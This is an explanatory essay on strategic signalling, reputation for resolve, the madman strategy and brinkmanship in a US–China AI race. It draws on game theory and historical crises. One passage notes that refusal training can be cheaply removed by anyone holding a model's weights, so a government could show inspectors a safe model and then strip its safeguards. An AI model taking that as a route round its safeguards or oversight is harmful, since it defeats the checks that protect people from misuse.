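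A foreign government might instead see the same announcement as evidence of what the United States can do. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* likewise warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may weigh costs differently from governments.

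### Why AI signals are hard to read

A rival can photograph a data centre from a satellite, but the picture will not show which models run inside or what they can do. A government could demonstrate a powerful system to prove that its threats are serious, but the demonstration might help the rival copy the system or defend against it. Proving that a system does not exist is even harder. Patell and Guest note that this might require monitoring large amounts of computing power across a whole country to rule out secret data centres.

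Even a fully visible model may reveal little about its owner's intentions. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines foundation models, general-purpose AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Because turning a civilian model to military use is cheap, other states find it hard to tell why a government is developing one. A tank factory is much better evidence that a state is preparing for war.

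A rival that inspects an AI model learns only about that version. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but according to Patell and Guest, anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo this training. A government could therefore show its rival a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, then remove the restriction after the inspectors leave. Repeated inspections would help and would turn a single signal into an installment cost, but the rival would have to trust that the inspections would continue.

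Spending on AI is a poor signal of resolve when it also makes money. Suppose a state spends 4 on a data centre instead of a military exercise, and the data centre earns back 3 from ordinary customers whatever happens in the dispute, for a net cost of 1. If building it would make the rival yield, an irresolute state that values the prize at 3 would gain 2, so resolute and irresolute states would both build it. To separate them, a data centre that still earned back 3 would have to cost more than 6, so that its net cost exceeded the value of the prize to the irresolute state. If it earned back more than it cost, both would build it even without a rival.

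A rival could infer resolve more easily from AI spending that few businesses would choose. For example, a government could put its data centres deep underground, which costs more and does little for ordinary customers. This would be a reducible cost, like that of a bomb shelter, because the value of the extra protection in a conflict would offset the expense. But a state that feared an attack might build the same way without intending to press its own demands, so the rival would have to work out which motive was behind the construction.

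## Reputation for resolve

A government that cannot judge its rival's resolve from what the rival is building may still judge it from what the rival did in earlier disputes. A reputation for resolve is what others believe, based on a side's past conduct, about how much loss or risk it will accept rather than yield. If such beliefs form, a side that yields loses more than the issue at stake because it invites further demands. A side that would otherwise back down then has a reason to carry out its threat.

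### The chain-store paradox

Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (working paper 1974, published 1978) that this reasoning is harder to justify than it looks. A chain store operates in several markets. In each market in turn, a new competitor decides whether to enter. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. Sharing is better for the chain in any single market, but fighting the first few entrants to frighten off the rest seems sensible.

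In the last market, however, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the last competitor enters because it foresees this. A price war in the second-last market therefore cannot deter the last competitor, so the chain shares that market too. The same argument applies to each earlier market, back to the first. If all the players reason this way and know that the others do, the chain never fights and every competitor enters. Selten found this implausible as a prediction and thought that explaining real behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

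### How a small doubt changes the result

Two articles in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* presented another solution. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) kept the players fully rational but made the competitors slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs.

Their model also fits a series of disputes between two governments. Suppose that China can challenge American chip rules once in each round, and the United States either yields or fights, for example with sanctions that hurt both countries. An ordinary United States would rather yield in any single round, while a tough one would rather fight.

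| | China | Ordinary United States | Tough United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **China challenges, United States yields** | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| **China challenges, United States fights** | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

If the chance of a fight is *f*, China's expected payoff from a challenge is 0.5(1 − *f*) − 0.5*f* = 0.5 − *f*, so it challenges when *f* is below 50%. Suppose China thinks there is a 5% chance that the United States is tough. Only the tough type fights in the last round, so China challenges.

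With five rounds left, the ordinary type has a reputation to protect. If it yields once, China learns that it is ordinary and challenges in every later round, whereas fighting leaves China unsure which type it faces. In equilibrium the ordinary type would fight a challenge about 79% of the time. China does not challenge, because it faces an 80% chance of a fight, though the tough type accounts for only 5 of those 80 percentage points.

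The 80% chance of a fight follows from what China would believe after one. By Bayes' rule, a fight would raise China's estimate of the chance that its rival is tough from 5% to 5/80, or 6.25%, which is exactly the level at which China would be undecided about challenging with four rounds left. If the ordinary type fought more often, a fight would be weaker evidence of toughness, so China would challenge again in the next round and the ordinary type would have gained nothing by fighting. If it fought less often, a fight would be such strong evidence that the ordinary type would always want to fight.

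Under Kreps and Wilson's general rule, a challenger holds back if the probability it assigns to its opponent being tough exceeds its single-round threshold raised to the power of the number of rounds left.

| Rounds left | Belief in toughness needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% |
| 5 | about 3.1% |
| 10 | about 0.1% |

A perceived 5% chance of toughness therefore deters China with five rounds left, but not with four. With more than ten left, a 0.1% chance is enough.

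In the companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) obtained similar behaviour from a different doubt among competitors, who suspect that the established firm might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. They found that a reputation is worth more, and justifies larger losses, when the firm can use it more often and cares more about later profits. Kreps and Wilson add that similar behaviour can arise even when every competitor knows the firm's payoffs, if each is unsure whether the others know them.

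The weakness of both models is that their results depend on which small doubt the modeller assumes. If a rival suspects that the United States might be tough, the United States has reason to act tough, but if the rival suspects that it might be irrational, it could have reason to act irrationally instead. Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that a cleverly chosen doubt could produce almost any behaviour.

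### When both sides have a reputation to protect

China would also be protecting a reputation, and the United States would be unsure how tough China was. Kreps and Wilson show that the disputes then become a drawn-out game of Chicken, in which each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first. An ordinary type on either side gives up with a small probability in each round.

A small chance that China will give up can keep the United States fighting, even if the United States would rather yield in a single dispute. Suppose the equivalent of ten rounds remain and each round without a challenge is worth 2 to the United States. Winning the contest is then worth about 20, and the United States loses 1 by fighting for another round, so a 5% chance per round that China gives up is enough to keep it fighting. Two governments with these preferences can fight for many rounds because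 the first to yield loses all the later ones.

A challenger that expects only one dispute has little reason to fight for a reputation. A small country that hosts data centres and expects a single dispute with Washington over chip licences might yield if resisting would harm it more than the chips would benefit it.

### A race that ends in one contest

A reputation for resolve matters much less if both governments expect the AI race to end in one decisive contest. They might think, for example, that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. An ordinary government would then have no later disputes in which a reputation for resolve could help it, so its rival should expect it to yield.

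If China has held back in every earlier round, it has learned nothing about American resolve, and its belief that the United States is resolved is still 5%. The United States is better placed if it has fought in earlier rounds, but in the model a fight in the second-last round raises China's belief only to 50%, which leaves China undecided. The model also implies that challenges will come shortly before the end, in this case when four rounds remain.

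Judging a government's resolve by its record assumes that the stakes are the same in every round. A government that gave way over chip licences might still fight to prevent a rival's permanent dominance, so in a decisive contest its interests would probably be a better guide to its behaviour than its record.

Reputation keeps more of its value if nobody knows which dispute will be the last. How much more depends on how much worse fighting is than yielding. In the game of Chicken with payoffs of −1 for yielding and −10 for colliding, a fight loses nine points more than yielding, and each challenge it deters saves one point. Fighting is worthwhile only if it deters more than nine later challenges on average. If every round has the same chance of leading to another, that chance must be above 90%. Building a reputation therefore makes more sense in disputes over export licences, where a fight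 may be only slightly worse than yielding, than in disputes that could end in catastrophe.

### Do states judge each other by past conduct?

Leaders often act as if their reputations matter. President Truman justified American intervention in Korea by saying that failure to respond "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". But the leaders of other states may not draw the conclusions he feared.

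*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) describes several scholars who looked for evidence that leaders judge an adversary's resolve by its past behavior and found little. In 1996 Jonathan Mercer argued from psychology that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances but are more likely to attribute its firmness to its character, so a state might earn a reputation for resolve but not for weakness. In 2005 Daryl Press published case studies of Europe in the 1930s and of Soviet-American relations in the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted their opponents' behavior from how often those opponents had backed down. They looked at military power and the interests at stake. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about how the United States would behave in Europe or East Asia from its actions in less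 important regions.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that past conduct affects what leaders believe about an opponent's interests. An official who says that Britain doesn't care about some islands may think so because Britain gave up others, even if the official never mentions them. They also argue that Press looked too late, because leaders consider an opponent's record when deciding whether to start a dispute, and then concentrate on new information such as troop movements during the crisis.

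They illustrate both points with Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than fight over colonial questions. Argentine leaders discussed these precedents before the invasion, so a historian who studied only the crisis that followed would miss them. Britain did fight, which shows that a reputation can influence a decision even when it leads to a wrong prediction.

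Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to fighting. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force in the previous ten years, giving recent cases more weight. They then estimated how likely another country was to start a dispute with it, controlling for military strength, distance, alliances, type of government and other factors.

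| Past conduct of the target | Its chance of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, counting only challengers to whom it had not yielded | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new dispute also over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

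These are multiples of a small risk, since the record contains only about a dozen incidents a year worldwide. Countries that yield may also differ from others in ways that make them more likely to be attacked. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly addressed this by comparing each pair of countries with itself over time, and the effect of yielding remained. That comparison removes lasting differences between countries, but it cannot rule out that a government was becoming more vulnerable just when it yielded. The finding about victory is weaker because it disappears without a control for how many disputes a country had been in, and because a victory demonstrates military strength as well as resolve.

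Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what the past conduct was. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, gave 1,804 Americans a story about two unnamed countries in a territorial dispute. Participants who read that Country A had backed down in earlier crises put the chance that it would stand firm this time at 35% on average, compared with 80% among those who read that it had stood firm before. In a second experiment, with a detailed story about a confrontation between the United States and Iran, the figures for Iran were 32% and 66%.

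The experiments show that people draw conclusions from past conduct when someone tells them about it. A government has to find the relevant precedents itself and weigh them against intelligence reports, so the effect on its decisions could be much smaller. Renshon and colleagues expect leaders to reason about reputation at least as carefully as the public does, but did not test any leaders.

Other kinds of dispute offer some support. *What American Credibility Myth?*, a 2016 article by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo on the security website War on the Rocks, reports that governments that concede to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges. It also mentions evidence of reputation effects in government borrowing and economic sanctions. In a reply on the same site, a critic accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States has to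 intervene in one country to coerce another.

Press's cases are good evidence that leaders in a crisis rarely base their arguments on an opponent's past retreats, and the statistical studies are reasonable evidence that states that yield are challenged more often afterwards. Both findings could be true if leaders use an opponent's record mainly to decide whom to challenge.

### Whose reputation, and on which issues?

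A leader's personal reputation is lost when the leader leaves office. In the first experiment by Renshon and colleagues, some participants read that Country A had changed leaders since the earlier crises. Past firmness still raised their estimate of its resolve by 35 points, so a large part of the reputation belonged to the country. When the same leader was still in office, the effect was 16 points larger if that leader had very little control over foreign policy and 24 points larger if the leader had complete control. In the story about Iran, these increases were only 5 and 11 points. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no difference between countries that had changed leaders since yielding and countries that had not.

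If people attach reputations to whoever makes the decisions, the reputation for resolve over chips belongs largely to the American president as long as the Commerce Department sets the rules. A future president would inherit less of that reputation than if Congress had written the same rules into law. A president close to leaving office would also have less reason to make sacrifices for a reputation that his successor could not use.

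Companies can have reputations too. Milgrom and Roberts cite official studies of shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, and an account of IBM's pricing that suggests the company feared a weak response would attract more entrants. They concede that it is hard to tell whether the shipping lines cut prices to deter later competitors. Renshon and colleagues' experiments covered only countries and leaders, so they do not show whether a foreign government would distinguish an AI developer's record from that of its home country. Chinese military researchers who treat Google DeepMind as an extension of American power might not separate the two.

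A reputation also seems to carry over poorly from one kind of issue to another. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, yielding in a dispute that was not about territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges than yielding over territory did, and the effect could have been due to chance. They found a similar pattern for disputes about a country's form of government. For disputes about policy, the category closest to most arguments over AI, yielding did not predict new challenges. They suggest this may be because the category contains too many different kinds of dispute.

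A government's record in past wars, or on tariff threats it later withdrew, is probably weak evidence of what it would do about advanced AI. Its record on chips should matter more in the next dispute over chips. The reason for a retreat matters as well. If American officials thought China had held back on a chip rule because it feared any economic conflict, they would expect it to hold back on other issues. But if they thought it cared little about that rule, they would learn almost nothing about how it would act on other issues.

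### The cost of keeping a reputation

In the chain-store model, an early fight preserves the defender's reputation but does not improve it. Both types of defender would fight at that stage, so the fight does not change the challenger's belief, whereas yielding would damage the defender's reputation. A government in this position has to respond even when the issue is trivial, because a single concession would reveal its type. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that reputation is so powerful in their model partly because they made it unusually easy to destroy.

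A state can lose far more defending its reputation than was at stake in the original issue. According to *What American Credibility Myth?*, a 1965 US Defense Department memo attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. In 1975, after that war, Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, and President Ford responded aggressively to show that the United States was still resolved.

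Toughness may also fail to prevent later disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that earlier statistical studies by Paul Huth and others found that states that had bullied an opponent in one crisis often did worse against it in the next, as did states that had been too conciliatory. They also cite research on long-standing rivals which found that a country that had backed down was more likely to start a later dispute. If a government forced its rival to yield over chips, the rival might therefore try to prove its resolve on another issue, possibly one where a clash would do far more damage.

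## Perceived irrationality and unpredictability

A government with no record of firmness can instead seek a reputation for being capable of anything. In the madman strategy, a government seeks concessions by appearing irrational or unpredictable enough to carry out a ruinous threat. Richard Nixon named the strategy while looking for a way to end the Vietnam War. McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), quotes him telling an aide that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe "I might do anything to stop the war". He said his staff would let slip that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that North Vietnam's leader would soon be "begging for peace".

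Economists had worked out the logic about a decade earlier. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior fellow at Harvard, lectured on coercion in Boston in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of one of these lectures, models a threat as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. If carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener too, he can still make it plausible by binding himself, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or appearing irrational. Later that month, in "The Political Uses of Madness", Ellsberg argued that when war would be very damaging, a blackmailer is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". Schelling agreed, writing that many attributes of rationality "are strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations".

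Neither of them seems to have recommended the strategy. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant to warn the United States about how its adversaries might behave. History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* finds no civilian strategist of the late 1950s who advocated it. Henry Kissinger, who later helped Nixon practise the strategy, had criticised deliberate ambiguity in 1957 because he thought an enemy might take it to mean that the United States did not intend to resist at all.

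### What counts as madness

People use "mad" to mean at least four different things. A leader can be irrational, for example by launching a war in a fit of anger without weighing the consequences. He can seem irrational to others, whether or not he is. He can have extreme aims, such as wanting one province at any price, and pursue them rationally. He can also be unpredictable.

Extreme aims, irrationality and unpredictability can each occur without the others. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, was certain that Hitler would go to war if he did not get the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler's extreme aims made him easier to predict. A rational player in a game of Chicken can deliberately be unpredictable by leaving the choice to chance. A leader who retaliates furiously after every insult is irrational but predictable.

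The target of a threat acts on what it believes, so only the impression the threatener gives matters. Ellsberg described two impressions that could help a blackmailer: that he is "at least 1% likely to do anything", or that he is rational but values things differently from most people. McManus adds the question of how far the madness extends. It may affect only one issue or appear only under provocation, or it may be part of the leader's character and affect everything. She expects limited madness to help a leader and unlimited madness to harm him, and illustrates each combination of type and extent with a case.

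| | Extreme aims | Decisions that ignore consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **On some issues, or when provoked** | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Possibly helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59 |
| **On all issues, at any time** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion of Iraq | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi against the Reagan administration |

### The argument in steps

The case for the madman strategy rests on three premises:

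1. A sane leader would not carry out the threat.
2. The target believes that this leader might.
3. The target believes that yielding will end the danger.

If all three are true, and the target would rather yield than run the risk, it yields.

The premise that a sane leader would not carry out the threat holds in Chicken, where a player loses ten points by carrying it out and one by backing down. It fails for many smaller threats. A sane government might well impose an export ban that hurts its own companies a little and its rival a lot, so it doesn't need to seem mad for the threat to be believed. Seeming mad is mainly useful for threats of disaster.

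The worse a collision would be, the less irrational a leader must seem for a threat to work. Suppose the United States threatens to press whatever China does, and China thinks there is a probability *p* that it would really do so. China gets −1 by yielding and, as before, an expected 1 − 11*p* by pressing, so it should yield if *p* is above 2/11, or about 18%. If each side would lose 1,000 points in a collision instead of 10, a probability of 0.2% is enough. A leader whom China thinks 1% likely to carry out the threat would therefore get his way when the loss is 1,000 points, but not when it is 10.

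A worse collision doesn't make a leader's threats more credible if everyone knows he is sane, but if he may be mad, it reduces how much madness he has to display. This is why the idea of appearing mad appealed to people thinking about nuclear war.

### Can a sane leader pass for mad?

Public ranting is strong evidence that a leader is mad only if sane leaders seldom do it. Suppose China thinks that 2% of leaders are mad enough to collide rather than yield, that all mad leaders rant, and that one sane leader in twenty rants as a tactic. The chance that a ranting leader is mad is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%, so China yields. If one sane leader in five rants, the chance falls to about 9% and China presses. When the tactic succeeds, it encourages more sane leaders to rant, which makes ranting weaker evidence of madness.

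Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, argue that a leader's reputation forms early and that foreign observers will not believe he is mad unless he consistently ignores the harm his actions do him. A sane leader would find this hard to fake because he would want to stop when the harm became serious.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first had some success with acting unstable. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a treaty that would end their military access to West Berlin. According to McManus, Western officials had described him as "impetuous and unstable" and worried about how much he drank. The British were alarmed enough to favour recognising East Germany and negotiating a new agreement on access. But in March 1959 a State Department report argued that his mood swings were a tactic, and Vice President Nixon concluded the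 same after visiting Moscow that July. President Eisenhower thought that backing down would gravely damage America's position in the world, and he held firm. Khrushchev disavowed the ultimatum in September.

The British and American reactions suggest that a leader whose madness is in doubt can influence a target already inclined to give way, but not one that cares enough about the issue to accept some risk of war. Even so, according to History News Network, Nixon later praised Khrushchev for cultivating a reputation for rashness that "scared the hell out of people".

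Democratic leaders may have more trouble feigning irrationality than dictators do. All four leaders in McManus's cases were dictators, and she leaves open whether an elected leader can acquire the same reputation. A rival might believe that a president was unstable and still expect his cabinet, his generals or the legislature to stop him. Nixon seems to have anticipated this, since he wanted to signal that his own staff could not restrain him.

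### Would yielding end the danger?

The weakest premise in the case for appearing irrational is that the target expects to be safe once it yields. Pauly's assurance dilemma is especially severe for a leader who seems mad, because the target has less reason to trust a promise that it won't be punished after complying.

Suppose the United States might collide with China even after China has yielded, with probability *s*. China's payoff from yielding is then −1 − 9*s*, and its payoff from pressing is still 1 − 11*p*. If *p* is 30%, China should yield only if *s* is below about 14%. If *s* equals *p*, China should press unless a collision is certain, because yielding concedes something without making a collision less likely. A leader who seems just as likely to attack whether or not the rival yields therefore gains no bargaining advantage from being feared.

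A leader with unlimited aims creates a different problem. China may be sure that he will fight if it refuses his demand and stop for now if it agrees, yet expect him to make another demand when he is stronger. Suppose China expects a war in any case, and would lose 10 points by fighting now or 12 by fighting later. If it would also lose 1 point by yielding, then yielding first and fighting later would lose it 13 in total, so it is better to fight at once.

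McManus finds both kinds of reasoning in her cases. The British gave way over the Sudetenland partly because Hitler had assured Chamberlain that it was his last territorial ambition in Europe. Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win over his colleagues, but that would itself suggest how much the assurance mattered to them. Less than six months later, German troops occupied Prague. Hitler had succeeded by making unlimited aims look limited, and he could not expect this to work again.

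Saddam Hussein failed to give any such assurance. British intelligence described him as "a judicious political calculator", but President George W. Bush called him a madman and doubted that anyone could contain him. Bush's officials expected him to keep seeking power and weapons, so his decision to readmit weapons inspectors in late 2002 did not prevent the invasion. The Clinton administration had concluded that pressure could restrain him. A leader who cultivates a reputation for madness cannot control what kind of madness his opponents see, or whether their successors will agree.

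American officials thought Qaddafi, the Libyan leader, might lash out at any time. In 1986, after a bombing at a Berlin discotheque, the United States struck targets in Libya, including the barracks where he lived. President Reagan said publicly that the strikes would give Qaddafi reasons to change his behaviour. McManus thinks the administration more likely hoped to kill him, which is what one would expect if it believed he could not be influenced.

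These cases make the argument plausible but don't prove it. McManus chose four well-known leaders, and the two whose madness seemed unlimited were also far weaker than the United States. She replies that American leaders would probably have tolerated more provocation from these two if they had not seen the provocation as part of a pattern. That may be right, but Saddam's fate might have been different with a large nuclear arsenal.

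### Nixon's secret nuclear alert

Nixon tried the strategy in October 1969. He and Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, ordered a series of military moves without telling even the most senior American commanders their purpose. Air and naval forces took part from the North Atlantic to the western Pacific, and late in the month B-52 bombers flew patrols over the Arctic. The White House kept the alert secret from the American public but expected Soviet intelligence to notice it.

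According to Seitz and Talmadge, Nixon intended his nuclear alert to convince Soviet leaders that he was desperate enough to risk nuclear war, so that they would press their North Vietnamese allies to negotiate. Moscow eventually detected the alert but could not work out what it meant. Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders connected it with their border conflict with China and thought the United States was telling them to back off. The alert did not end the Vietnam War on American terms.

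One explanation for the alert is that Nixon did want to deter a Soviet attack on China. If so, Moscow understood him better than the usual account suggests. But historians still disagree about the alert's purpose decades later, with many of the documents public, so its meaning was unlikely to be clear to officials who had only radar tracks and intercepted messages.

The episode also shows that for such a threat to work, the target has to know what it is supposed to do. Erratic behaviour makes this harder, because an observer who cannot predict a leader's actions will also struggle to interpret them. Nixon added to the difficulty by sending an unexplained signal to one government in the hope of changing the conduct of another. The alert is weak evidence on whether frightened leaders yield to a madman, since the Soviet leaders may never have received the threat.

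### Tests on many leaders and in surveys

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) ran the first statistical test of the madman theory across a large number of cases. She used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness, then tested whether such a reputation discouraged other states from starting disputes with the leader's country (general deterrence) and whether it helped the leader bargain successfully once a crisis had begun.

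One researcher, who used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness, found that such a reputation weakened general deterrence. In crisis bargaining it was sometimes harmful, though it may have helped under certain conditions. She attributes the harm to a commitment problem, the same difficulty in credibly promising peace that appears in her historical cases. News reports are an indirect measure of what foreign governments believe, and journalists may be quicker to call a leader mad if he is already in conflict with his neighbours, which would make madness look more harmful than it is.

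Experiments avoid that bias. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and reached a more favourable conclusion about perceived madness than most earlier research. It gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also had significant drawbacks at home that could cancel those advantages.

Disapproval at home might weaken a leader's strategy of appearing irrational in two ways. It gives him a reason to drop the act, and a rival who reads about it in American newspapers can expect him to do so. Schwartz's experiments provide evidence of the disapproval, but its effect on a rival is a guess.

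*Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk at CEIBS, a business school in China, also draws on a survey and survey experiments. It reports that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but promises of peace less so, especially when the leader's reputation for madness is very strong. If that is correct, a leader does best to seem slightly mad, but that impression is hard to control.

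Psychologists have found that negotiators who show anger or swing between emotions can win larger concessions, as McManus notes. But laboratory negotiations usually end when the participants reach a deal, so they leave out the main danger of yielding to a madman, which is that he may come back later with more demands.

Schwartz's results need not conflict with McManus's statistics. Seeming mad could help a leader a little in a crisis that has already started and still make others more likely to start one. A leader who expects a single confrontation would then have some reason to try the strategy, while one who expects many would have reason to avoid it. A reputation for resolve, by contrast, is worth more the more often a government can use it.

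In a 2020 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, Seitz and Talmadge examined leaders who had tried the madman strategy and found that it mostly failed. They argue that leaders struggle to convince others that they are mad, to make their demands clear, and to assure targets that complying will spare them. The sample may be biased towards failure, since people are more likely to remember a leader as mad rather than bold if his gambles ended badly. Even so, the three difficulties are consistent with the other evidence.

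### Trump and the madman strategy

Donald Trump has openly favoured the approach. In a speech during his 2016 campaign, quoted by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of diplomacy, he said, "We must as a nation be more unpredictable". In 2019 McManus thought Trump's reputation could be an asset against states such as Iran and North Korea if he showed that his volatility had limits and stopped praising the strategy in public.

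Assessments from 2025 and 2026 are mostly negative. Seitz and Talmadge examined Trump's use of tariffs, which his treasury secretary had defended as "strategic uncertainty". They point out that he retreated from his most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April 2025, which showed that he cared about costs. Some on Wall Street began using the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

Canada could not tell what would satisfy Donald Trump. He justified his measures against it by citing its defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, and he reopened a trade agreement that he had negotiated himself. Seitz and Talmadge accept that he has won some concessions, for example from Britain, but they attribute these to the size of the American economy. The effect of his temperament is hard to separate from the effect of American economic power, because a threat from a strong country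 is more frightening whatever its leader is like.

Fortune (2026) argued in January that a leader who repeatedly blusters and then retreats becomes more predictable. It added that Iran, Russia and China already regard the world as unstable, so volatility doesn't frighten them and may lead them to probe, hedge or escalate.

A more violent test came in April 2026, after about six weeks of war with Iran. All Rise News' *'Madman Theory' Fallacy* recounts Trump's threat that a "whole civilization will die tonight" and the fragile ceasefire that followed. Defenders of the strategy can point out that the ceasefire came after the threat. A critical commentary in Washington Monthly (2026) quotes Congressman Jim McGovern's objection that Trump had agreed to stop bombing in return for the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open before the bombing started.

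The sequence alone cannot show that the threat produced the ceasefire, since Iran had also been under attack for weeks and may have had other reasons to want a pause. McGovern fairly points out that even if the threat worked, it restored part of what the war had disrupted.

### Unpredictability in an AI race

These findings can be applied to AI only by inference, because the studies tested how people react to a leader who seems mad and how such leaders fare in disputes between states. None tested whether a leader's apparent madness would make a rival build AI faster or slower.

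Appearing mad can help a leader in an AI race only if the rival believes that a catastrophe would follow if neither side yielded, and that it can avoid the catastrophe by yielding. In theory, a rival who believes both should yield even if there is only a very small chance that the leader would refuse to back down. But governments disagree about the dangers of rushed AI. And if Chinese officials believed that an American government was careless enough to cause an AI disaster, they would expect to face much the same danger whether or not they slowed their own work.

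Yielding in an AI race also takes longer than in most crises. Britain could settle the Sudetenland question by signing an agreement, but a country that agrees to hold back on AI has to keep doing so for months or years, and may grow weaker meanwhile relative to a rival that doesn't hold back. Throughout that time it has to believe that its restraint will bring some reward, and it has little reason to if its rival is unpredictable.

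A rival facing a government that seems erratic might respond by speeding up. Suppose China fears that the United States, once far ahead, might abuse its lead and leave China with a payoff of −30. Falling behind without abuse gives China −1, and a collision gives it −10. Once China puts the chance of abuse above 9/29, or about 31%, yielding looks worse than a collision. For China, the game has then changed from Chicken to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and threats to press on no longer work. The figure of −30 is arbitrary, but the effect is general, because rivals have more to fear from a government's success the more erratic it seems.

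A rival might also hide its work. Openness about data centres and models makes sense if a country expects to be left alone when inspectors find nothing wrong, but a volatile opponent could use the same information to choose targets or make new demands. Saddam Hussein readmitted inspectors and lost power anyway, and other governments may have concluded that cooperating with inspectors would not protect them. Concealment would make a later agreement to slow down harder to verify.

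The most dangerous response would be to strike early. The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts* reports another of Ellsberg's lectures from 1959, in which he warned that the Soviet Union might attack if Khrushchev saw some probability of an American first strike. The Bush administration similarly preferred to fight Iraq before Saddam became more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman warn that an American superintelligence project could provoke a Chinese attack, and that danger would probably be greater if China thought the American government erratic.

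McManus's argument suggests that if any form of madness could be useful in an AI race, it would be an extreme aim on a single issue. For example, a government might convince its rivals that it would accept almost any loss to keep AI systems from controlling nuclear weapons, and that its threat had no other aim. A rival could comply without falling behind in the race, and could see that the demand was limited. But a government that is also competing over chips, minerals and technological leadership would find it hard to persuade anyone that its extreme aims were limited to one issue.

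## Shared risk and brinkmanship

A leader can make a threat of disaster believable without seeming mad. He can take a step that might lead to a disaster neither side wants, and that he might not be able to stop once things start to go wrong. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Brinkmanship means raising this shared risk to get the other side to yield first.

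In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling imagined two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But if the ground is loose and the wind is strong, one of them can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where he might slip.

A small risk of disaster is easier to threaten credibly than a certain disaster. In the running game of Chicken, if China presses, a collision leaves the United States nine points worse off than yielding, so a threat to collide isn't credible. A step with a 5% chance of collision leaves it only 0.45 points worse off on average than yielding immediately, even if it has to yield afterwards. The step is worth taking if it has at least a 24% chance of making China give way.

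In the late 1980s the American political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a formal model. In its simplest form, two states take turns choosing whether to give in or go on, and each decision to go on raises the chance of an accidental collision. If both know each other's payoffs, the side that tolerates less risk gives in at once, because it knows it would have to give in later anyway and would gain nothing from the added danger. Crises therefore occur when each side is unsure how much risk the other will bear. The less resolute side can then win if its rival overestimates its resolve.

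### Critical risk

A side's critical risk is the highest chance of collision at which it still prefers holding firm to yielding. In the running example, holding firm is worth 1 − 11*p*, where *p* is the chance of a collision, and yielding is worth −1. The critical risk is therefore 2/11, or about 18%, the same figure as for a leader who might be mad, though the danger now comes from events that may get out of hand. In general:

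critical risk = (win − yield) / (win − collision)

Ellsberg used this idea in his lectures on blackmail.

Critical risk rises quickly as yielding becomes more painful. Here winning is still worth 1 and a collision −10.

| Payoff for yielding | Critical risk |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2/11, about 18% |
| −3 | 4/11, about 36% |
| −9 | 10/11, about 91% |
| −10 | 11/11, or 100% |

If the payoff for yielding is −10, yielding is as bad as colliding, so no level of risk makes a side prefer to yield and the game is no longer Chicken. If yielding is worse than colliding, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

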